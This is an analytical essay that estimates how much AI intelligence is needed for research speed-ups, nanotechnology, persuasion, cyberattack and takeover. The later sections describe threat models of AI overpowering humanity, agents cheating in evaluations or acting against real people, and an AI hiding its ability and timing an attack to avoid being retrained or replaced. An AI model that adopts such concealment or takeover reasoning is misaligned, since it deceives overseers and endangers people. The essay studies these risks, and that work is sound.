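In economics, the marginal return to an input is how much one more unit adds to output when the other inputs stay the same. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as such an input and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

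He lists five factors that can limit the answer. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells and animals still take as long to grow as before. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in a prediction grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about ten days. People also impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth factor is the laws of physics, which can't be broken.

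Most of these limits loosen with time. An intelligent system that has to wait for animal experiments might invent a cell test to replace them. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less later.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. He is optimistic about the field because he thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, often in small projects that others thought unpromising. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

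This is reasonable evidence that insight has been scarce, but it comes from looking back at successes. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of many oddities, and biologists would have had to investigate a lot of them to find the one that mattered. People who make several major discoveries may have better laboratories and more freedom than their colleagues, as well as more talent.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is 100 to 200 times the usual pace, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, which is 100 times. He objects to the one-year deadline because scientists have to repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment a certain number of times, and a year may be too short for that no matter how much other work they do in parallel.

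### When experiments can't be hastened

Suppose a project takes ten years, including one year of experiments that nobody can speed up. If a system does the other nine years' work a thousand times as fast, that work takes about three days. The whole project takes a year and three days, so it is 9.9 times as fast. Doing that work a million times as fast would save only about three more days.

The result changes if better thinking reduces the number of experiments. Suppose the year consists of ten consecutive experiments of 36.5 days each.

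| Speed of thinking | Experiments needed | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 years | 1 |
| 1,000 times human | 10 | 368 days | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 times human | 10 | 365 days | 10 |
| 1,000 times human | 2 | 76 days | 48 |
| 100 times human | 2 | 106 days | 34 |

Once a system thinks fast, the quality of its experiments matters far more than further speed. For example, a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person and needs two experiments easily beats one that thinks a million times as fast and needs ten.

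There is a limit to how few experiments can be enough. An experiment with two possible outcomes can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, so picking one explanation from a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten such experiments, whoever designs them. A better scientist can use fewer experiments by ruling out most of the explanations beforehand or designing experiments with more than two outcomes.

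Laboratory space can also replace intelligence. A laboratory could run every experiment it might need at the same time, instead of waiting for each result before choosing the next experiment. With ten steps and two outcomes per step, it would run 1,023 experiments instead of ten, but they would all finish in 36.5 days. This doesn't work if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a new strain of mouse.

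Clinical trials are the longest experiments in medicine, and Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit takes a very large trial. As a rule, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the benefit needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. At about a year per drug, researchers could make several attempts within his 5 to 10 years.

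Ageing is harder to fit into that schedule. Amodei predicts that people will be able to live to about 150, but he concedes that nobody may know by the end of the decade whether a treatment has achieved this. Proving it directly in someone who starts treatment at 60 would take 90 years. Researchers would have to rely on biological markers that change quickly and that reliably predict lifespan, and Amodei considers finding them perhaps the most important step. He bases the figure of 150 partly on extrapolation from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75, though he acknowledges that this rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, not from slowing ageing.

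The commenter who mentioned an IQ of 1,000,000 raised the same difficulty. They wondered whether medical research is held back by a lack of intelligence, or whether most of the delay comes from preparing samples, injecting mice and waiting several weeks. If waiting is the main problem, greater intelligence helps only if it leads to faster experiments.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same model of research that was applied to computer chips in the section on computation. They set the parallel exponent λ at 0.75, and β, the rate at which progress gets harder, at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. A century of progress means a hundred years of improvement at that rate.

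To make technology improve ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5. The difficulty of finding new ideas then also grows ten times as fast, so research effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over a decade, that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, bringing it to about 620 times its starting level.

The model so far assumes that thinking is the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which thinking accounts for 70% of research input, and laboratories and physical work account for the other 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, thinking would have to increase about 7,400 times by the same calculation. Their allowance of 10,000 times is therefore more than the model requires.

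These multiples refer to the research effort of the whole world, which has roughly ten million researchers according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If one researcher is 1H, a thousandfold increase means ten billion H of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even this is well within reach. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-millionfold in the decade after it matches human effort, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

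However, the result depends heavily on the formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider one in which progress grows with the logarithm of research effort, as it might if extra researchers ran out of separate tasks and had to wait for experiments. Both formulas predict the same effect from adding a few researchers today. But making progress ten times as fast takes about a 163,000-fold increase in research effort under the second formula, compared with 21.5-fold under the first, even before ideas get harder to find. Under the second, the ten-millionfold increase makes progress only about 13 times as fast. They accept that this makes their case less clear. No country has ever increased its research effort a thousandfold in a decade, so we can't tell from history which formula is right.

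They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning the experiments that remain. They also point out that a century of progress is an average across fields. It could come from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments, even if medicine made no progress. Their estimate therefore can't be used to work out what level of AI would cure any particular disease.

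### The case for molecular machines

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Eric Drexler, who wrote his 1991 thesis on the subject, proposed machines that would instead assemble molecules piece by piece, using arms, belts and gears far smaller than a cell. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that built on his ideas, describes a factory that might fit on a desk and turn simple gases such as propane into products with every atom in its intended place. If such a factory could copy itself, one would become about a billion after 30 doublings.

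Yudkowsky has described how an AI might gain power by building diamond-like machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. The AI would start with machines based on proteins or DNA and use those to build stronger ones. Supporters point out that bacteria already copy themselves, so self-copying molecular machines are possible. They also argue that a designer could use much stronger materials than the ones evolution used to build bacteria.

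The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* quotes an objection from chemistry that a tool can't simply put an atom where it is wanted, because many surrounding atoms have to guide the reaction. The tool would therefore have to be "something very much like an enzyme". If so, machines meant to surpass biology might end up resembling it.

The attempt to build a nanofactory gives better evidence of the difficulties. titotal recounts that the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build one in the early 2000s. They planned large-scale molecular assembly by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030. One early study simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool could reach the surface, but it tended to pull the atoms away when it withdrew. It failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. In a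 later simulation the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Two of the tools would also fuse if they met.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months of work on diamond, it had only a few poor images of the surface. The microscope's tip had to be sharp to a single atom, and each time the diamond damaged it, the team had to repair it on a metal sample and start again. The team never placed carbon atoms on diamond. It moved to silicon, where it built a switch that worked by mechanical force.

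titotal concludes that at the current pace, such nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. Earlier forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1995 Drexler was suggesting a date of about 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest. Other kinds of nanotechnology have done better. Researchers have built molecular motors and folded DNA into tiny robots that attacked tumours in mice.

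### A million superintelligences

Kokotajlo accepts much of this history but thinks it answers the wrong question. He wants to know what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not what a few scientists did in ten. His estimates and titotal's differ less than one might expect:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond-like nanofactory is physically possible | About 80% | 0% to 10% |
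| Some self-copying machine could outdo living things | 95% | Over 95%, but by an unknown margin |
| A million superintelligences would build a powerful nanofactory within a few years | About 50% | Probably not; no figure |

They also agree that a galaxy full of superintelligences could build any physically possible nanofactory if it had a million years. Kokotajlo starts there and reduces the resources to a solar system, then a planet, and finally a million superintelligences on Earth. At each step he asks whether there would still be enough insight, computation and experiments. He expects insight to be plentiful, so one of the other two will probably run out first.

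titotal expects it to be experiments. If the AI relies on people in a laboratory, it has to work at their pace. If it wants to replace them, people first have to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replies that people who only carry out instructions can work much faster than people who also have to decide what to do, and that a cooperative country might build the laboratory in a year or two. Both admit that their probabilities are guesses.

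### Whether simulation could replace experiments

In a separate forum debate, the head of a company trying to build Drexler's machines argued that no AI could design them by thought and simulation alone. He believes the machines are possible, but says that researchers lack the necessary data and that calculating the answers would take too much computation.

Chemists often use density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how electrons behave. The computation it requires grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so a thousand times the computation can simulate only ten times as many atoms. For some more accurate methods, it grows with the fourth power, so the same increase allows 5.6 times as many. Exact calculations require far more computation than either.

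He says that simulations of diamond-building reactions that needed little computing power gave precise predictions that failed in the laboratory, though he names no specific case. He also says that DFT ignores the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules on which most of the designs depend. The simplest versions do ignore them, but chemists have corrections for this. His stronger point is that nobody can check a new approximation on unfamiliar structures without experiments. Published results are an unreliable substitute, because many don't replicate and the AI could not tell which.

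An opponent in the debate suggested that a superintelligence might get around this by finding patterns that people have missed in existing data, inventing better approximations, or asking a laboratory to run one especially informative experiment. It might also consider only designs that are easy to predict. The last suggestion seems the most promising, because a designer doesn't have to understand every possible molecule. Engineers build reliable bridges by choosing shapes whose behaviour they can calculate. But nobody has identified a class of molecular machines that is both useful and this predictable.

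Another participant proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, think for a billion years. They could use 10<sup>30</sup> computer operations in total but could run almost no useful experiments. He gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology, and added that a superintelligence could be even more capable.

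The engineers would do ten trillion person-years of thinking, about six million times as much as OpenBrain's AI workforce does in its busiest month in AI 2027. But each would get only 10<sup>17</sup> computer operations a year, which a single H100 chip could do in less than two minutes. The company head objected that even the total computation was unrealistic, because the largest supercomputer would need 30,000 years to provide it. Colossus 2 could now provide it in about 29 years at its peak speed, though at a lower precision than chemists usually need.

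He answered with a thought experiment of his own. A team could spend a billion years thinking about how many fingers he was holding behind his back, but without looking, they could only guess.

That comparison is too pessimistic about chemistry. The number of fingers doesn't follow from anything the team knows, but with enough computation the team could use known equations to work out how a given arrangement of atoms behaves. It couldn't use them to find out which arrangement is on the laboratory bench, such as where there is a stray hydrogen atom or what shape the microscope's tip has after touching the diamond. Moriarty's team had trouble with this kind of fact, and more thinking would not have revealed it.

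The supporters have a good case that self-copying machines better than bacteria are physically possible, and even titotal agrees, but they have not shown that building them is practical. The sceptics have shown that working with diamond is much harder than the theorists expected, and that the need for experiments would probably limit the speed of progress. But their evidence comes from a small, underfunded human project, so we can't infer from it how many experiments a far better mind would need. Without that number, nobody can calculate what multiple of H nanotechnology requires, and neither side has tried.

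### What AI has discovered so far

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it should show the effects of faster thinking first. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down, and according to the proof, it can.

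International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. At Davidson's rate of 36,000 tokens for an hour of expert thought, that is as much thinking as about 41,000 people would do in the same 88 hours. At Aschenbrenner's rate, it is as much as about 250,000 people would do.

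Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Two weeks later, mathematicians believed it was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Even though the proof needed no experiments, people can still only understand it at human speed.

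This shows that a system of roughly 41,000H was enough for the problem, but a smaller one might have been too. Mathematicians were also already close. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes how Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, with help from commercial AI models, and had a breakthrough in August. They published Lean versions of their result, which concerns a neighbouring set of equations. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into its software, and says he got no answer. OpenAI denies all the allegations about the proof's origins, according to Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

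In biology, some successes came from specialised tools that could not do most of a biologist's job. Digital Watch's *AI-designed proteins surpass nature in genome editing* describes a Spanish team that trained a language model on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The model designed new gene-editing enzymes that worked in human immune cells. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, used another design platform to create a new protein that cuts DNA. These tools did not need general intelligence near 1H, but people had to choose the problem and test the results.

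General models can now do some of this design work. In 2026, Anthropic had its Claude models design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be a first step towards a drug. The models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and two outside companies helped test the designs in the laboratory, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. When a model handled all the targets in one session, 23% to 27% of the designs worked. Most of the targets were well studied, but the company added two newer ones and told the models to check that their designs were original, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. A binder still has to go through the same trials as any other potential drug.

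A second Anthropic project tests Amodei's claim about overlooked discoveries more directly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and selected 20 for closer study. An expert would have needed weeks or even months. If that means three weeks to three months of full-time work, the agents together were 6 to 25 times as fast as the expert, which puts the group well above 1H by speed. But they used about 20,000 agent-hours, so each agent did only 1/166 to 1/38 of the expert's work per hour, far below 1H.

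One agent noticed a pattern of repeated DNA, similar to CRISPR, next to the genes for an enzyme and a mystery protein. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A Stanford team independently described a similar but distinct system. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released, but other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

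Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments suggest that the enzyme system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the system's function is still unknown.

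## What level persuasion, cyberattack and overpowering humanity are said to need

Researchers can test existing AI systems on persuasion and cyberattack because neither depends on slow laboratory work. Nobody can test whether an AI could overpower humanity, but many arguments about this assume that the AI would persuade people and break into computers, so these test results are a good place to start.

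### Out-persuading professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AI models, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuader's effect is how much further the ratings moved than in the control group.

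The human persuaders ranged from random online workers, through the top tenth of entrants to a persuasion tournament and 19 professional canvassers, to elite debaters, including four world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The best persuaders in every group except the random workers could win up to £1,000.

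| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | AI's level, with that group as 1H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7H |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9H |
| Tournament's top tenth | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8H |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6H |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4H |

The effect has a true zero, so these multiples are meaningful for this kind of conversation. They are also small compared with the AI's advantage in speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. The models were therefore more than 500 times as fast at writing, but only 1.6 times as persuasive. The other person still needs over a minute to read the AI's reply at 250 words a minute.

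In another test, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and send them about as slowly, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI therefore seems to have won mainly by supplying more material, and there is little sign that its individual arguments were better than the debaters'.

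The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was at 3.2H. This multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If we hold the AI's effect fixed, that range puts the AI between 1.8H and 14H.

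Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who rated the policies again, typically ten months after their first ratings, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The multiple had therefore risen from 1.8H to nearly 5H, even though the AI had lost about 85% of its effect. The second multiple means very little, because the human effect was too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

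The participants were paid to hold these conversations, and outside a study most people would not give a stranger 14 minutes. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) concludes that AI systems probably don't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch's scale of persuasive ability runs from the median human to the median professional, then to the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, and finally to "genuinely superhuman persuasion". The scale includes building relationships, capturing attention and founding ideologies, which the experiments didn't test. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly warns that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder.

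### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network for an AI to attack. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

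A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before. Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, complete nearly all 32 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

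Small gains in reliability have a large effect on a long chain of steps. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a system that succeeds at 96.3% of steps will finish all 32 steps about 30% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98.4% will finish about 60% of the time. An improvement of about 2% at each step therefore doubles the chance of taking over the network. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the example shows how an ability can seem to appear suddenly after a modest improvement.

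These networks were easy targets because they were small and undefended, AISI gave the models initial access, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned to add active defenders, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no results from a defended network. In July, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to treat the success rates as approximate.

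### Above experts at one task and below them at another

Claude Opus 4.6 was included in both sets of tests. It raised about three times as much money as professional canvassers, but on average it got only halfway through an attack that AISI thinks a human expert could finish in 20 hours. Its 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about 12 hours. Later models that could finish the attack were still poor at other expert work, such as designing evaluations of AI.

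Opus 4.6 out-persuaded professionals while it was still below experts at other work, so a prediction that AI would do this at 1H, the level of an expert across all professional work, would have been too late. A threshold low enough to fit persuasion would be too low for the network attack, which Opus 4.6 couldn't finish. We could give each ability its own threshold, but we would have to find each one by testing systems at that ability, and by then we would already know what we wanted the threshold to predict.

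### How small an advantage might be enough

Opinions differ on how much better than people an AI would have to be to overpower humanity. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may be enough, because small intellectual advantages can have large practical effects and compound quickly.

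It matters a great deal which dimensions a machine is superior on. Stockfish is far above every human at chess, which gives it no power over anyone. Superiority at making money, planning or military strategy would be more useful. A lead of 1.4 to 3.2 times over professionals in text-based persuasion, measured in short conversations with volunteers, is clearly not enough on its own to overpower humanity.

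Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's advantage to be substantial. They point out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if one neural signal took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, doing about 190 years of thinking in a week. They offer this as a bound on what physics allows, not as a forecast.

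The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them work, starts from a much higher level. Its *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A system far better than humanity at war could presumably win one, so the definition almost implies that a superintelligence could overpower us. It doesn't establish how far below that level a system could be and still succeed.

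MIRI argues that AI will pass through the human range too quickly for this to matter much. Its example is Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Yet Go programs had needed more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top. Both can be true because professionals occupy only a small part of the human range. Which timescale is the better guide depends on whether a system could threaten humanity with abilities in the middle of that range or only with abilities near the top.

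*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) defines "dangerous AI" by its effects rather than its level of intelligence, as AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe. Such an AI doesn't have to be an AGI, improve itself or pass for human in conversation. It might act alone and win most conflicts with people, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or be part of a state that already has large surveillance systems and nuclear weapons.

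In one of his scenarios, the danger comes from the number of AI systems rather than their individual ability. Billions of copies of a roughly human-level system, each at about 1H, might create an economy that outcompetes ours or that people could stop only by military force.

Turchin's definition suits systems with very uneven abilities, because it doesn't require averaging them. But it can't be used to predict which systems will be dangerous, since we first have to work out what a system could do in the world. His definition for weapons requires the AI to speed up their creation "by several orders of magnitude", but that multiple refers to the time a project takes, which has a true zero, and not to intelligence.

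### Conquistadors and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites the Spanish conquistadors as a small group that dominated much larger ones through relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning. Both sides had essentially the same brains, so each person would be at 1H if H measured the ability of a brain.

The case therefore shows that a group can win without better brains, but not how much better brains would help. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, but by the time he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. His talent for diplomacy supports the idea that a newcomer can gain power by exploiting existing conflicts, but nobody planned the epidemic.

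People also tend to remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with similar weapons and marched inland with about 300 men, only four of whom are known to have survived. The same technological advantage can end in conquest or in near-total loss, so it doesn't explain the conquest alone.

The other common example is the human advantage over other apes, which does involve a difference in brains. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (excerpted on *Superintelligence*, a page in an archive of his blog) summarises Yudkowsky's argument that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little about the world, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. If we measure by neurons and take the animal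 with fewer neurons as the reference each time, both steps were from 1H to about 4H, so the same multiple had very different consequences.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or accumulate culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so Christiano expects them to leave fewer such gains undiscovered. Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either, and that general intelligence developed for simpler purposes turned out to be enough. Alexander is eventually persuaded that the comparison between chimpanzees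 and humans deserves little weight.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is also a poor basis for estimating what multiple of human intelligence an AI would need to overpower humanity, because human power didn't come from brains alone. For most of our species' history, people with brains much like ours had no guns or spaceships. Their power grew enormously as they accumulated knowledge and organised in larger groups. Better brains made this possible, but they don't account for how much power people have now. An AI might benefit from accumulated knowledge sooner, because it can start with much of what people have already written down. But it might also face resistance that early humans didn't, since chimpanzees never tried to monitor them, limit their tools or shut them down.

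### What a far smarter system would still need

People who doubt that intelligence is enough to overpower humanity point to logistics. An AI runs on chips, which need electricity, and power grids need operators, fuel and spare parts. Without people to run them, many grids might fail within days. A system that won by wrecking the human economy could soon lose its own power supply. To survive, it would first have to automate enough mines, factories and power stations to do without people. That would take time, however fast the system could think, and people might notice and intervene.

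One reply is that an AI could take control without wrecking the economy. It could earn or steal money and use payment, persuasion, deception or threats to get people to work for it. Joseph Stalin took control of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence, even though his rivals wanted to stop him. But he already held a powerful post in the Communist Party, and he spent years building and then breaking alliances. His career shows that gaining control of a state doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but it also supports the sceptics' point that the process takes time and depends on one's starting position.

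A second reply is that a very small base might be enough. Suppose people disappeared and one human-level AI remained, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots would scavenge chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from spare parts. If this colony doubled every month, it would grow a billionfold in two and a half years. If it doubled every year, that would take 30 years, about as long as a solar panel lasts. The colony would eventually have to make its own chips, but it could use simpler methods than today's industry, which is designed to keep costs low.

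Whether this would work depends mainly on what the robots can do. If they can't repair one another, raising the AI from 1H to 1,000H helps only if the AI can design better robots and get them built with the tools at hand. Machines that can build copies of themselves from common materials would remove most of the difficulty, if feasible.

The sceptics make a good case that a sudden takeover is harder than comparing intelligence alone suggests. Their argument is weaker against a gradual takeover, in which people build the robots and automated factories themselves because doing so is profitable. By the time a system no longer needed people, it might not have to be much more intelligent than they are to overpower them.

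### Why the threshold moves

The level an AI would need depends on the defenders as well as the task. In AISI's undefended network, a system with a 30% chance per attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If its first failure alerted defenders who shut it out, its chance would stay at 30%.

Defenders can also catch an attacker partway through. If they had a 10% chance of stopping it at each of the 32 steps, even an attacker that never made a mistake would finish only 3.4% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60% to about 2%. A more capable attacker might avoid detection more often, but its success rate would then depend on its skill relative to the defenders', not on its level alone.

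Defenders can use AI too. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models that anyone can download perform about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the downloadable models can. This temporary lead helps only defenders who have access to the closed models and use them to find and fix weaknesses.

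The number of systems deployed matters as well. An AI that could hold 10,000 conversations at once would take about a quarter of an hour to have as many as a typical canvasser has in a career. But it would need 10,000 people willing to talk to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms can restrict access by checking who their users are. A company that runs one copy of a model with no internet connection faces a different risk from one that runs a million copies of the same model with access to email.

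Access can also replace intelligence. Turchin observes that an AI doesn't need to build weapons if it already controls some, or to escape from its creators if they keep giving it the hardware it needs. It also has less to work out if it can look up the answer in surveillance data. He adds that causing a catastrophe becomes easier as technology improves, so the level of AI required may fall even without more access.

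A system may also get more access than its developers intend. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A threshold based on the assumption that a system will stay inside its test environment would be too high if the system can get out.

### Waiting for IQ 800

Alexander's essay also uses a supposed threshold in an argument about strategy. He imagines an AI that wants to destroy humanity. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it suspects that it would need an IQ of 800 to build a suitable weapon. Its best strategy is to wait a year, and to hide how intelligent it is if people would otherwise turn it off. Progress would look slow to observers until the AI no longer needed to hide.

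An IQ of 800 has no defined meaning, but the argument holds for any measure on which the AI is below the required level, expects to reach it, and believes an early attempt would probably fail. Because the growth is exponential, the size of the threshold has only a moderate effect on the wait. The AI would wait six months if it needed 400 and two years if it needed 3,200.

The risk of waiting matters more. Suppose an attempt would have a 5% chance of success now and a 90% chance in a year. The AI does better by waiting unless the chance that someone will discover, retrain or replace it in the meantime is above 94%. But if it already had a 50% chance of success, waiting would be better only if that risk were below 44%. Replacing models every few months therefore makes waiting less attractive, which prevents some attempts but could make others happen sooner.

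The illustration also treats the threshold as fixed while the AI improves. If defenders' progress doubled the required IQ every year, the AI would need two years to catch up instead of one. If it doubled every six months, the AI would never catch up. And if the AI was hiding its ability, its test scores would be too low, so the defenders might not know how fast they had to improve.
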